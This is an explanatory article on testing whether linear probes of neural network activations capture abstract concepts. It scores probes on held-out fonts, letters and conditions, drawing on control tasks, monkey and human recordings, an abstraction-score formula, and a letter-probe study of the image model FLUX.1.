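# Testing whether a probe has found an abstract concept by scoring it on unseen fonts, letters and formats

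## What a probe is and what an unseen font tests

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether that activity encodes some property of the input, such as which letter an image shows or whether a word is a noun. Probes take little compute to train and are easy to score, but a high score is harder to interpret because the classifier may depend on an incidental feature of the examples, such as the typeface. Researchers can check for this by training the probe on some typefaces and scoring it on others.

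### Activations, layers and probes

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, puts the sums through a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. If a layer has 1,000 activations, each input corresponds to a point in 1,000-dimensional space, and studying what the layer represents means studying how those points are arranged.

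A linear probe works on these points. For each possible label, it has one weight per activation and a constant. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and the constant, and outputs the label with the highest total. For a list of activations $h$, the probe computes $Wh + k$, where $W$ has one row of weights for each label and $k$ contains the constants. Training adjusts $W$ and $k$ on examples with known labels, while the network stays frozen, meaning that its own weights do not change. With only two labels, the probe reduces to a single weighted sum and a threshold, which is how Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, introduce the "decoders" that neuroscientists fit to brain recordings. They also give a good reason to use linear decoders, which is that a neuron further along could compute the same weighted sum, so whatever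 the decoder finds is in a form that the brain could use directly. The same argument applies to an artificial network, because its next layer also begins with weighted sums.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, date the linear probing of intermediate layers to 2016, when two language groups and one vision group introduced it independently. The vision researchers, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. An example with letters shows why the comparison to craftspeople is better.

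### Twenty-six letters in ten fonts

A dataset might contain the 26 capital letters in ten fonts, with twenty images of each letter in each font that differ slightly in position and size. That makes 5,200 images of 260 distinct shapes. The dataset is called crossed because it contains every letter in every font. The letter is the property to probe for, and the font is the condition, which means a value of some other property that also varies across the dataset. A researcher runs all the images through a network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a probe to predict the letter from them.

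Researchers usually score a probe with a random split. They shuffle the images, train the probe on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. On average, sixteen of the twenty Baskerville G's land in the training set and four in the test set, and the same goes for every other shape. The test images are therefore new copies of shapes from the training set.

A probe can pass this test at a layer that doesn't represent the concept of a G. Suppose the layer gives each of the 260 shapes its own activation vector, and the vectors of the ten G's have no more in common with one another than with those of the Q's. If no vector is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least 260 activations, then some set of weights $W$ maps each vector to its correct letter. Such weights would exist even if we shuffled the letter names among the shapes. As long as the vectors for the twenty copies of a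 shape lie close together, the weights also classify the test copies correctly, and the probe scores close to 100% by memorising what each letter looks like in each font.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas make the same point about the eye. A decoder that tells a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog would succeed even on recordings from the retina, where responses to cats in general and dogs in general are mixed together, if it were tested on new recordings of the same pictures. Adding more pictures doesn't fix this, because a linear decoder has a weight for each response channel and can fit many particular pictures. The test must use different cats and dogs from those in the training pictures.

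For letters, different fonts correspond to the different cats. In a held-out-condition test, the researcher trains the probe on, say, eight of the fonts and scores it on the other two. Transfer is the probe's performance under conditions absent from its training. Memorising the 208 training shapes does not by itself help the probe classify the 52 new ones. At the imaginary layer with 260 unrelated vectors, weights that fit the training shapes have no relation to the new shapes, so the probe does no better than guessing. For the score to stay high, a G in an unseen font has to fall on the G side of boundaries learned from the other eight fonts. This depends on whether the direction that separates G from Q is nearly the same from font to font.

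Testing on an unseen font rules out memorising only to the extent that the font differs from those used in training. If a probe were trained on Times Roman and tested on Times Roman Bold, memorising would still work almost as well. Baluja (2016) trained networks on thousands of fonts to recognise and imitate typographic style, and therefore tested them on 1,000 whole font families absent from training. Baluja grouped the fonts by the similarity of their names, so a test font could still look like a training font with an unrelated name.

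### Which splits are possible

The same grid permits other tests. In *Does FLUX Know What It's Writing?*, a study of the image-generating model FLUX.1, Chang, Feucht and colleagues score a letter probe on unseen fonts, a font probe on unseen letters, and a probe that distinguishes capitals from lower case on unseen fonts. In each test, every value of the probed property occurs in training, and only the condition is new.

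A font probe cannot be scored on unseen fonts in this way, because it can only predict fonts from its training set. If it was trained on ten fonts, every prediction it can make for an eleventh is wrong, whatever the layer contains.

Del Rio, Hurtado and colleagues (2023) report a zero of this kind in *Studying Generalization on Memory-Based Methods in Continual Learning*. Continual learning means training a network on a sequence of tasks without letting it lose the earlier ones. They generated 10,000 images of ten characters in ten fonts and trained a six-layer network to name the font. For each character they left one font out of training, so ten of the hundred combinations never occurred, although every font and every character did. Then they fitted linear probes to the frozen network. A probe with a separate label for each font–character pair scored zero on the ten absent pairs, and almost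 100% once its training included them. The zero was almost inevitable and is not evidence about the layer, because no training example carried those ten labels and training therefore only pushed their outputs down.

Their separate probes for font and for character are more informative. Both did worse on the absent pairs than on familiar ones, with a smaller gap for characters, but neither fell to zero. Leaving out pairs is an easier test than leaving out whole fonts, because the probe was trained on each font in nine other characters, but it works for both properties at once. Del Rio and colleagues conclude that the network's representation has the information the task needs and that the classifier on top is at fault, partly because the font probe does well when its training includes the missing pairs. That result is weak support, because adding the missing pairs turns the test back into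 a random split, which a probe can pass by memorising.

Font recognition can be tested on unseen fonts by asking whether letters share a font instead of which font they are in. Baluja gave a network the letters B, A, S and Q in one font and a fifth letter, and trained it to decide whether the fifth was in the same font. On fonts absent from training, a vote among seven such networks was right 92.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These were full networks working from pixels, so the result shows how well they can learn to judge style from four letters, but not what another network represents internally.

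### Chance, ceiling and control tasks

Suppose the letter probe scores 60% on the two unseen fonts. With 26 equally common letters, guessing would score just under 4%, so the probe has clearly learned something that carries over to new fonts. If some letters are more common than others, the baseline is higher, because always guessing the most common letter is right as often as that letter appears. Whether 60% is a good score depends on the within-condition ceiling, which the researcher measures by training a fresh probe on some images in an unseen font and testing it on other images in that same font. If the ceiling is 98%, the original probe has lost more than a third of the achievable accuracy in moving between fonts. If the ceiling is 62%, it has lost almost nothing, and the letters in that font are hard to tell apart at this layer.

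The ceiling probe can memorise 26 shapes without harm, because it only has to show how much information was there to find. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that a middling score is hard to interpret without such a reference. A decoder that scores well above chance but well below perfect shows that some information is present, but its errors may come from measurement noise as easily as from the neural code. Researchers can record a network's activations exactly, which mostly rules out measurement noise, but the difficulty of the images and the amount of training data can still affect the score.

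Hewitt and Liang took another approach to the memorising problem, using control tasks. A control task is a version of the original task with the concept removed, which shows how well a probe does without it. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the concern that a probe trained to label parts of speech might have learned no grammar and only memorised that "walk" goes with "verb". To test for this, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept that label fixed wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe to predict the random labels. A probe can solve this task only by memorising. They called the difference between the two probes' accuracies selectivity.

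They ran this on ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in its context, with 45 part-of-speech labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the more complex one learned the meaningless control labels almost as well as the real ones, and even the linear probe memorised many of them. They also probed a version of ELMo whose contextual layers had random weights. The linear probe still scored 96.3%, so accuracy alone barely distinguished the trained network from the untrained one.

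The equivalent control task for letters would give each of the 260 shapes a random letter name, so that Baskerville G might count as a T and Helvetica G as a B. A high score on a random split of that task would show that the probe can memorise the names of individual shapes. On unseen fonts, the probe could do no better than chance at the control task, because a new shape's random name has no connection with anything in training. A control task therefore estimates how much memorising could have contributed to a score, while leaving out fonts prevents that contribution.

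*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser, and that the task may be too trivial to resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the premise that a control score measures the probe alone. When its experiments replaced the trained language model with one that had random weights, accuracy on the control task fell substantially, so the score depends on the representation as well. Neither objection has displaced the method, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the answer to the problem. The survey describes the control as random labels for inputs, but omits that each word must keep the same label for there to be anything to memorise. If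 each input got a fresh random label, no probe could beat guessing on test data, and selectivity would shrink to accuracy minus chance.

### When the letter and the font vary together

Suppose a dataset contains only the letters A and B, with every A in Baskerville, which has serifs, and every B in Helvetica, which has none. The dataset is confounded because letter and font vary together, so either predicts the label. A probe that detects serifs gets a perfect score on a random split. Serifs are then a surface cue, a feature of the input's form that predicts the label in the training data without being the concept. No control task will reveal this fault, because control tasks measure a probe's capacity to memorise, and detecting serifs requires hardly any.

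Holding out Helvetica doesn't help here either, because all the B's are in Helvetica and the training set would have none. The researcher has to make new images with the fonts swapped, so that A is in Helvetica and B is in Baskerville. A probe that detects the letter will classify these correctly, while one that detects serifs will score 0%, compared with 50% for guessing. A score far below chance is a good sign that a probe has learned the cue instead of the letter. The confound is rarely this complete in real datasets. But if nine in ten of the A's have serifs, serifs still help predict the letter, and using them will still raise a probe's score on a random split.

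Showing every letter in every font ensures only that the font doesn't predict the letter. M is wider than I in nearly every typeface, so a probe that relied on width would tell them apart in unseen fonts too. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the same problem with animals. A decoder that separates new cats from new dogs may be using the ears or the eyes, so they suggest testing it on artificial images that contain only some of the features.

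With a ceiling and a transfer score in hand, there are four possible results.

| Within condition | Transfer | First reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The layer carries the property in a form that the tested fonts share. A surface cue common to all of them could produce the same result. |
| High | Low | The information is there in each font, but the probe relied on features that do not carry over. |
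| Low | Low | A linear probe cannot find the property at this layer, or had too few examples. The result has no bearing on abstraction. |
| Low | High | Something is probably wrong with the comparison. Often the ceiling probe had far fewer training images than the transfer probe. |

A probe can score high within each font but transfer poorly to unseen fonts, a pattern that a random split hides. Poor transfer doesn't show that the layer lacks a direction for G that works in every font. Many sets of weights may separate the training examples, and with only a few fonts to train on, training may have found weights that fit only those fonts. Training on more fonts rules out more of these weights.

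### Hofstadter's letter "a"

The table of letters and fonts is older than probing. Hofstadter (1982), in *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics*, replied to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, whose program Metafont draws typefaces from numerical settings such as stroke width and serif length. Hofstadter printed 56 capital A's from a type catalogue and argued that no geometric feature is common to them all. The A of the typeface Stop, for example, seems to be neither open at the bottom nor closed at the top. In his view, A is a mental abstraction, and no finite set of adjustable settings could generate every A and nothing else. He then drew a table with a column for each letter and a row for each typeface, and asked what the items in a column have in common and what the items in a row have in common. Hofstadter and McGraw (1993), in *Letter Spirit*, call the first categorical sameness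 and the second stylistic sameness. They proposed a program that would take one or a few letters in some style and design the rest of the lowercase alphabet to match.

Scoring a letter probe on unseen fonts tests whether a network represents what the items in a column have in common, and scoring a font probe on unseen letters tests the same for a row. The variety of Hofstadter's A's also limits what a pass can prove. Ten conventional book typefaces may well share some geometry that a probe can use, so success on two unseen ones doesn't show that the probe would work on a typeface as unusual as Stop.

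Tenenbaum and Freeman (2000) took up the problem with fairly simple mathematics in *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models*. They quote Hofstadter's later remark that "What is the letter 'a'?" may be "the central problem of AI". In the version of their model they used for fonts, each letter $c$ has a list of numbers $b_c$ that is the same in every font, each font $s$ has a matrix $A_s$ that is the same for every letter, and the picture of the letter in that font is the product, $y_{sc} = A_s b_c$. The model is called bilinear because its output is linear in the letter when the font is fixed, and in the font when the letter is fixed. They fitted it to 62 characters (capitals, lower case and digits) in five fonts, then gave it a sixth font, Monaco, without the capitals A to I. They estimated a matrix for Monaco from the other 53 characters and multiplied it by the lists already fitted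 for A to I to draw the nine missing letters.

The results had roughly the right shapes, with Monaco's upright posture and thin, even strokes. The demonstration is impressive, but it is a weak measurement because there was only one test font and the authors judged the letters by eye. They also chose by eye how closely to hold Monaco's matrix to the best blend of the five training fonts. They needed this constraint because an unconstrained matrix has 173,280 free numbers and produced nothing recognisable.

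Tenenbaum and Freeman's speech experiments have proper scores and are closer to what a probe does. The data were eleven vowels from fifteen speakers, with speakers taking the place of fonts. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new sound the label of the most similar training sound. Trained on eight speakers and tested on the other seven, it got 56% right, where chance is about 9%. The bilinear model got 75.8%, but it used labels showing which test sounds came from the same speaker, and it fitted a new matrix to each speaker during classification. Without those labels it got 69.8%. Results varied so much with the choice of speakers that Tenenbaum and Freeman repeated the experiment, leaving out each of the fifteen in turn. The bilinear model then averaged 74.3%, compared with 63.9% for nearest neighbours.

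A probe with fixed weights cannot adapt like that. It classifies each letter in the new font separately, using weights learned from other data, as the nearest-neighbour classifier did with its stored sounds. Tenenbaum and Freeman note that people recognise a letter in an unfamiliar font more easily when they see it among other letters in that font. Low transfer in a frozen probe may therefore mean only that reading the new font takes some adjustment, which the test does not allow.

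## Monkey neurons and the geometry of transfer

Whether a letter probe works on an unseen font depends on how a layer arranges its activations for each letter in each font. Neuroscientists worked out much of this geometry using recordings from monkeys. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) named a decoder's score on held-out conditions cross-condition generalisation performance, or CCGP. Others had run similar tests, often on one variable at a time, but Bernardi and colleagues tested every two-way grouping of their trial types. In one brain area, they found a variable that a decoder could read easily when tested on a random split of the trials, but that did not transfer at all to held-out conditions.

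### A rule the monkeys had to infer

Two rhesus monkeys held down a button and looked at one of four familiar fractal images. After the image vanished, the monkey had to release the button for two of the images and keep holding it for the other two. A correct response earned a drink for two of the images. For the other two it earned nothing, but it spared the monkey a time-out and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials the rules switched without warning. Every image now required the opposite response, and two of the images also changed whether they earned a drink. The rules switched back and forth many times in a session.

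Each set of rules is a context. Four images in two contexts make eight types of trial, which include every combination of context, reward value and correct action, so the dataset is crossed. The monkeys could not see the context, except on a tenth of trials where a coloured frame showed it. Bernardi and colleagues left those trials out. Just after a switch, the monkeys did worse than chance on the first image. After seeing one or more images under the new rules, they did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under those rules, so they had apparently inferred that the rules had changed for every image.

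The recordings covered 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. The electrodes picked up only a few neurons at a time, so the researchers assembled artificial population responses. For a given type of trial, they took each neuron's spike count from a randomly chosen trial of that type and put the counts into one list, which serves the same role as a layer's activations.

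### Thirty-five groupings and two baselines

There are 35 ways to divide eight types of trial into two groups of four. Context, value and action account for three of them. Bernardi and colleagues trained probes for all 35, first splitting the trials at random into training and test sets. For CCGP, they trained on three types from each group, tested on the remaining type from each, and averaged over all sixteen choices of the two held-out types.

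When the probe reads context, the context corresponds to the letter and the image to the font. In four of the sixteen choices, the same image is missing from both contexts during training, which is like leaving out a whole font. In the other twelve, one image appears in training only under the first context and another only under the second, and the test swaps them. As in the earlier test with swapped fonts, a probe that relies on the images will get these wrong.

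They also computed a parallelism score, which needs no classifier. They paired each of the four types in one group with a type in the other and drew an arrow from the first type's average response to the second's. Then they averaged the cosines of the angles between the four arrows. A cosine of 1 means two arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Because there was no set way to pair the types, they tried all 24 pairings and kept the highest average.

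With only eight points, some groupings will transfer by chance, so the scores need a baseline. One baseline shuffles the trial labels separately for each neuron, which destroys almost all the structure in the data, including whatever made the variable decodable. The other moves the eight clusters of trials to random positions while preserving their overall spread and much of the shape of the noise around each. Variables usually remain decodable after this move, but no direction recurs across trial types. Bernardi and colleagues used this second baseline for CCGP, so a significant CCGP means that a variable transfers better than it would if it were merely decodable.

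### Decodable without transfer

The clearest result is for context, where a random split gave an accuracy of about 0.9 in two brain areas but CCGP differed between them. CCGP was about 0.8 in the anterior cingulate cortex, in a window ending just before a response to the image could begin, and at chance in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in the 900 milliseconds after such a response could begin.

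Most of the 35 groupings were decodable in all three areas before the image response, but very few transferred. The context and value of the previous trial transferred in all three areas. The previous action transferred in the two prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, where it was still decodable when tested on a random split.

A toy layer with four activations, a smaller version of the earlier layer with 260 unrelated shapes, shows the geometry behind this. Suppose that a Baskerville G switches on only the first activation, a Baskerville Q the second, a Helvetica G the third and a Helvetica Q the fourth. A probe with weights $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ separates G from Q perfectly in both fonts, and training on a random split will find weights like these. A probe trained on Baskerville alone learns $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, since the last two activations were always zero, and it outputs zero for both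 letters in Helvetica. The direction from Q to G is $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ in Baskerville, which is at right angles to the direction $(0, 0, 1, -1)$ in Helvetica.

An artificial network gave Bernardi and colleagues a case in which they could guess the right answer beforehand. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above four. In the second hidden layer, probes with a random split scored close to 100% on all 35 ways of grouping the digits. CCGP beat its baseline on just two, parity and size, which were the two the network had learned to report. (Training is not always necessary for transfer, because random features can also transfer between conditions that look alike.)

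The evidence that CCGP matters for behaviour is weaker. When the monkeys made mistakes, CCGP for context fell significantly in all three areas, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate. Accuracy on a random split fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053, but none of these drops was significant. In the two prefrontal areas, CCGP and random-split accuracy fell by almost the same amount. The difference in significance arises mostly because the random-split estimates were about three times as uncertain.

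*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* provides a more direct comparison by following how prefrontal neurons represented the shape of a stimulus as monkeys learned a task. Over learning, the accuracy of a shape probe trained on one set of stimuli and tested on another rose to near the within-set ceiling, while accuracy within a set did not change detectably. The correlation between the neurons' shape preferences in the two sets was 0.15 early in learning, which was not significant, and 0.48 after learning.

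### From an angle to an accuracy

The parallelism score is an angle, whereas a held-out-condition test produces an accuracy. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived a formula that connects them. They call the cosine the abstraction score, $\alpha$. For letters, take the average activation for G in a font, subtract the average for Q in that font, and call the result $u$. With one such direction for Baskerville and one for Helvetica,

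$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{Bask}} \cdot u_{\text{Helv}}}{\|u_{\text{Bask}}\|\,\|u_{\text{Helv}}\|}.$$

There is no search over pairings here, because the fonts determine which averages to compare.

Now train a probe on Baskerville and test it on Helvetica. Yang and colleagues consider a simple probe whose weights point along $u_{\text{Bask}}$, so its output is the position of an image along that direction. In Helvetica, the average G and the average Q are a distance $\|u_{\text{Helv}}\|$ apart. Along the probe's direction the gap is only $\alpha\|u_{\text{Helv}}\|$, since the cosine is the fraction of one direction's length that lies along the other. If zero is halfway between the two averages, then G sits at $\alpha\|u_{\text{Helv}}\|/2$ and Q at the same distance below zero. Individual images scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ along the probe. The probe makes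 an error when the scatter carries an image across zero, and if the scatter follows a normal distribution,

$$\text{error} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\alpha\|u\|}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $u$ is the letter direction in the test font and $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. In a simulated network, the measured errors closely followed this curve.

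The quantity $\|u\|/2\sigma$ measures how distinct the two letters are in the new font. If it equals 2, the formula gives these accuracies:

| α | Angle between the letter directions | Accuracy in the unseen font |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 98% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 84% |
| 0 | 90° | 50% |
| −0.5 | 120° | 16% |

When the noise is equal in every direction, the 98% in the first row is also the highest accuracy this kind of probe can reach when trained and tested in the same condition. A 60° angle between the directions lowers accuracy by only 14 percentage points, and if the letters were twice as distinct, accuracy at that angle would still be 98%. Transfer accuracy can therefore be high even when the letter directions differ a good deal between fonts, so a researcher who wants to know how abstract a representation is should report $\alpha$ as well as the accuracy.

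Most letter probes are trained on several fonts, which improves transfer. Suppose nine fonts have letter directions of equal length, and every pair has $\alpha = 0.5$. The average of eight of these directions has a cosine of 0.67 with the ninth, because the peculiarities of single fonts partly cancel out. With $\|u\|/2\sigma$ still at 2, accuracy on the ninth font is 91%, compared with 84% when the probe is trained on one font. Even with unlimited training fonts, the cosine would reach only 0.71 and the accuracy 92%, because averaging the other fonts can't capture the ninth font's own peculiarities.

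### Interactions between letter and font

Letter directions differ between fonts when some of the activation depends on the particular combination of letter and font. Let $s$ be $+1$ for G and $-1$ for Q, and let $c$ be $+1$ for Baskerville and $-1$ for Helvetica. The average activation for any of the four combinations is then

$$\mu_{s,c} = m + s\,a + c\,b + sc\,d,$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $a$ is the effect of the letter, $b$ is the effect of the font, and $d$ is the interaction between them. A unit that responds to a Baskerville G and a Helvetica Q, but to neither of the other two, contributes to $d$. Subtracting Q from G gives a letter direction of $2(a + d)$ in Baskerville and $2(a - d)$ in Helvetica. If $a$ and $d$ are at right angles, the two directions have the same length, and their cosine is

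$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \nu}{1 + \nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\|d\|^2}{\|a\|^2}.$$

$\alpha$ is 1 when there is no interaction, 0.5 when $\nu$ is 1/3, and 0 when the interaction is as strong as the letter effect, as in the toy layer with four activations. A stronger interaction makes $\alpha$ negative.

Some interaction is compatible with good transfer. Without any, the averages for the eight types of trial in the monkey experiment would lie at the corners of a box, and probes would fail on many of the 35 groupings. Bernardi and colleagues built artificial boxes and adjusted their sides to match the measured CCGP for context, value and action. The real data gave a higher average accuracy over the 35 groupings than any of the boxes, between 0.70 and 0.75 before the response to the image and about 0.88 after it. Choosing the right response requires combining the image with the context. Bernardi and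 colleagues suggest that this mixing might explain why context stopped transferring in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in the later period, but they had too few neurons to test the idea.

The formula for $\alpha$ assumes that the interaction is at right angles to the letter effect. If instead the interaction points the same way as the letter effect and is half as long, the letter direction is $3a$ in Baskerville and $a$ in Helvetica. These are parallel, so $\alpha$ is 1, whereas the formula with $\nu = 1/4$ would give 0.6. The four averages now form a trapezoid, which Bernardi and colleagues list among the arrangements in which parallel directions can still transfer badly. If $\|u\|/2\sigma$ is 2 in Baskerville and the noise is the same in both fonts, it is only 2/3 in Helvetica, where accuracy falls to 75%. A probe trained on Helvetica would do no better, so accuracy falls because the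 letters are closer together in that font, not because the direction is wrong.

### A font that moves every activation

The font effect $b$ cancels out of the letter directions, so it doesn't affect $\alpha$, but it can still ruin a probe's accuracy. Yang and colleagues remove it before testing by subtracting the midpoint between the two Helvetica averages from every Helvetica image. An ordinary held-out-condition test skips this step and keeps the threshold the probe learned from the training fonts.

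Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1, $\sigma$ is 1 and $\|u\|/2\sigma$ is 2. In Baskerville, the probe's outputs average $+2$ for G and $-2$ for Q, and a threshold of zero gives 98% accuracy. If switching to Helvetica adds 3 to every output, the averages become $+5$ and $+1$. With the threshold still at zero, the probe classifies almost every G correctly but only 16% of Q's. With equal numbers of the two letters, accuracy drops to 58%, although the averages are still 4 apart. Moving the threshold to 3 restores 98% accuracy.

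The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen G gets a higher output than a randomly chosen Q. Here it is 99.8% in both fonts, because adding the same number to every output leaves their order unchanged. It does depend on the angle, and with $\|u\|/2\sigma$ still at 2, it falls to 92% when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 50% when $\alpha$ is 0. Low accuracy with a high AUROC therefore suggests a shifted threshold, while low values of both suggest a poorly aligned direction or letters that are hard to tell apart. Either pattern is a problem for someone who plans to use the probe with a fixed threshold, but only the second is evidence against a shared letter direction.

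If G's and Q's are equally common, a researcher can also correct the shift without labels by subtracting the average of all the Helvetica activations. If one letter is more common, the average lies closer to that letter's activations and the correction is inaccurate.

A shift can lower accuracy towards 50% but not below it if the two letters are equally common, the probe's outputs have the same spread for both, and $\alpha$ is positive. However many Qs the shift makes the probe mistake for Gs, the probe still gets at least as many Gs right. If the first two conditions hold, a score reliably below 50% therefore implies that $\alpha$ is negative.

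The threshold moves when the font effect has a component along the letter direction, so that the four averages form a slanted parallelogram instead of a rectangle. Bernardi and colleagues point out that transfer can then fail even though both pairs of sides are parallel. They add that the shape of the noise can tilt a trained classifier's weights away from the line between the two averages. In that case, $\alpha$ no longer predicts accuracy, which depends on the angle between the weights and the letter direction in the new font.

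### Nonlinearities in DINOv3 and Gemma 4

Part of the interaction between letter and font comes from the nonlinear function that a network applies to its weighted sums. For example, a G might add 1 to a weighted sum and a Q subtract 1, while Baskerville adds 1 and Helvetica subtracts 1. Changing Q to G then raises the sum by 2 in either font. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes the effect of the letter depend on the font, because changing Q to G still raises the value from 0 to 2 in Baskerville, but in Helvetica the value is now 0 for both letters.

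Yang and colleagues prove a general version for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, under symmetry assumptions like those behind the formula for $\nu$. The S-shaped error function, ReLU and its leaky variants never increase the size of $\alpha$, and usually reduce it.

The researchers looked for the same effect in two trained transformers: DINOv3, which encodes images, and Gemma 4, a language model. Both use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. They removed the GELU from the block just before the activations they were measuring, so that the weighted sums passed straight through, and ran the network again. In DINOv3 they measured the direction that separates two shapes across two colours, and its $\alpha$ rose or stayed the same at every layer. In Gemma 4 they used 18 bilingual concepts such as English–Spanish, each with 80 word pairs like "man" and "hombre". Removing the GELU raised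 $\alpha$ for all 18, and probe transfer improved or held steady for 17.

These results agree with the theorem, although it covers neither GELU nor transformers. The practical gain was small, averaging about one percentage point of probe accuracy in Gemma 4. The results are more useful for comparing layers or networks, because they show that $\alpha$ depends partly on whether the activations come from before or after a nonlinearity.

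Depth, by contrast, generally raises $\alpha$. In the linear networks that Yang and colleagues can solve exactly, $\alpha$ rises from layer to layer when the training targets are more abstract than the inputs. They found the same trend in small image classifiers and in the unmodified DINOv3. In recordings from the macaque visual system, $\alpha$ was also higher in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, an earlier area, for two concepts, whether an object is natural and whether it has limbs.

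### A reversed axis in the human hippocampus

Negative transfer has appeared in recordings from people. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 patients playing a chasing game. Each patient used a joystick to steer a yellow circle after prey, which were coloured squares that fled from it. Many trials had two prey, and the researchers called the one the patient eventually caught the "chosen" prey.

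Chericoni and colleagues trained a linear probe to read from the neurons whether the patient's own circle was on the left or right of the screen, then tested it on the position of a prey. It scored 0.73 for the chosen prey, where chance is 0.5, and 0.32 for the unchosen prey. A probe trained on the chosen prey scored 0.26 on the unchosen one. All three scores were far outside those obtained after shuffling the left and right labels. A probe trained on where the patient was looking scored 0.79 on the patient's own position and 0.62 on the chosen prey. Its score of 0.44 on the unchosen prey did not differ significantly from chance.

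Chericoni and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus represents the patient's own position and the unchosen prey's position along a shared axis, with left and right swapped, like photographic negatives. They count this as a kind of generalisation, since swapping the probe's answers would turn 0.32 into 0.68. Yang and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a concept has a perfectly linear representation only if $\alpha$ is $+1$, because at $-1$ the direction that encodes "square rather than circle" in one colour encodes the opposite in the other. The stricter standard is the relevant one for a frozen probe, which cannot detect when its answers should be swapped. Negating a sentence can cause the same problem for probes that read truth from language models.

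The reversal may also have a simpler cause. The positions in this game depended on one another, because patients steered towards the chosen prey and every prey fled from the patient's circle. If the unchosen prey tended to be on the opposite side of the screen from the circle, a probe that read only the circle's position would score below 0.5 on the unchosen prey and above 0.5 on the chosen one, even if the neurons carried no information about either prey. Shuffling the labels doesn't test for this, because it also breaks the link between the circle and the prey. A better check would use moments selected so that the circle and the unchosen prey were on the same side of the screen as often as on opposite sides.

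## Letters in unseen fonts in the image model FLUX.1

Earlier image generators were bad at writing legible text in pictures. FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, is much better at it. But if the prompt asks for a newspaper clipping without giving the wording, FLUX.1 draws well-formed letters that spell a mixture of English words and gibberish. Chang and colleagues asked whether a model that draws letters this well also represents them abstractly. They found that a letter probe transferred to unseen fonts only in the middle layers of the network.

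Chang and colleagues describe this as preliminary evidence, and the main text of their preprint is only four pages long. The abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 conference listing matches the preprint's, and a longer version does not seem to have appeared since. FLUX.1 is also an older model. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) calls FLUX.2 the company's latest model family.

### From pixels to activations

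Black Forest Labs has not published a technical description of FLUX.1, but *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reconstructs one from the code. An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers called latents, with 16 latents for every block of 8 × 8 pixels. A transformer generates new latents, which the autoencoder turns back into an image. The transformer groups the latents into tokens that each cover 16 × 16 pixels, and a linear map expands each token from 64 numbers to 3,072. The tokens pass through 19 blocks that have separate weights for image and text, then through blocks that use the same weights for both. In every block, an operation called attention passes information between tokens.

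To generate an image, FLUX.1 starts from latents that are pure noise and runs the transformer many times. Let $x_0$ be noise and $x_1$ be the latents of a finished image. In training, the transformer receives a mixture $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ and learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from noise to image. During generation, each run of the transformer predicts this direction, and the latents move a small step along it.

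Chang and colleagues used FLUX.1 Fill, which according to *TGIF2* (2026) has the same architecture but extra training in inpainting, or filling in a masked part of a picture. They printed characters on an evenly spaced grid, masked some of them and probed the ones that remained visible. For each visible letter, they joined the numbers from all the patches it covered end to end into one vector. They did this for the autoencoder's latents and for the activations of every transformer layer at the first denoising step. At that step the masked part is still pure noise, so any information in the activations about a visible letter comes from the picture that the researchers supplied.

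Joining the patches preserves each stroke's position, because the probe has separate weights for every position in the letter's cell. It also makes the vectors very long. A 64 × 64 pixel cell covers 16 tokens, or 1,024 numbers in the latents and 49,152 in a transformer layer. With that many weights, a linear probe can easily memorise its training shapes, so its accuracy on the training fonts is little evidence that it has found the abstract letter.

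### Where each probe transfers

The font probe, tested on unseen letters, and the capitalisation probe, tested on unseen fonts, had high accuracy on the autoencoder's latents and even higher accuracy in the transformer. Chang and colleagues report the transformer accuracy as 95% in their text but as perfect in the caption to their plot, so 95% is the safer figure to quote. The letter probe failed to generalise to unseen fonts from the latents, and in the transformer it generalised only in the middle layers. Chang and colleagues plot its accuracy but give no percentage in the text.

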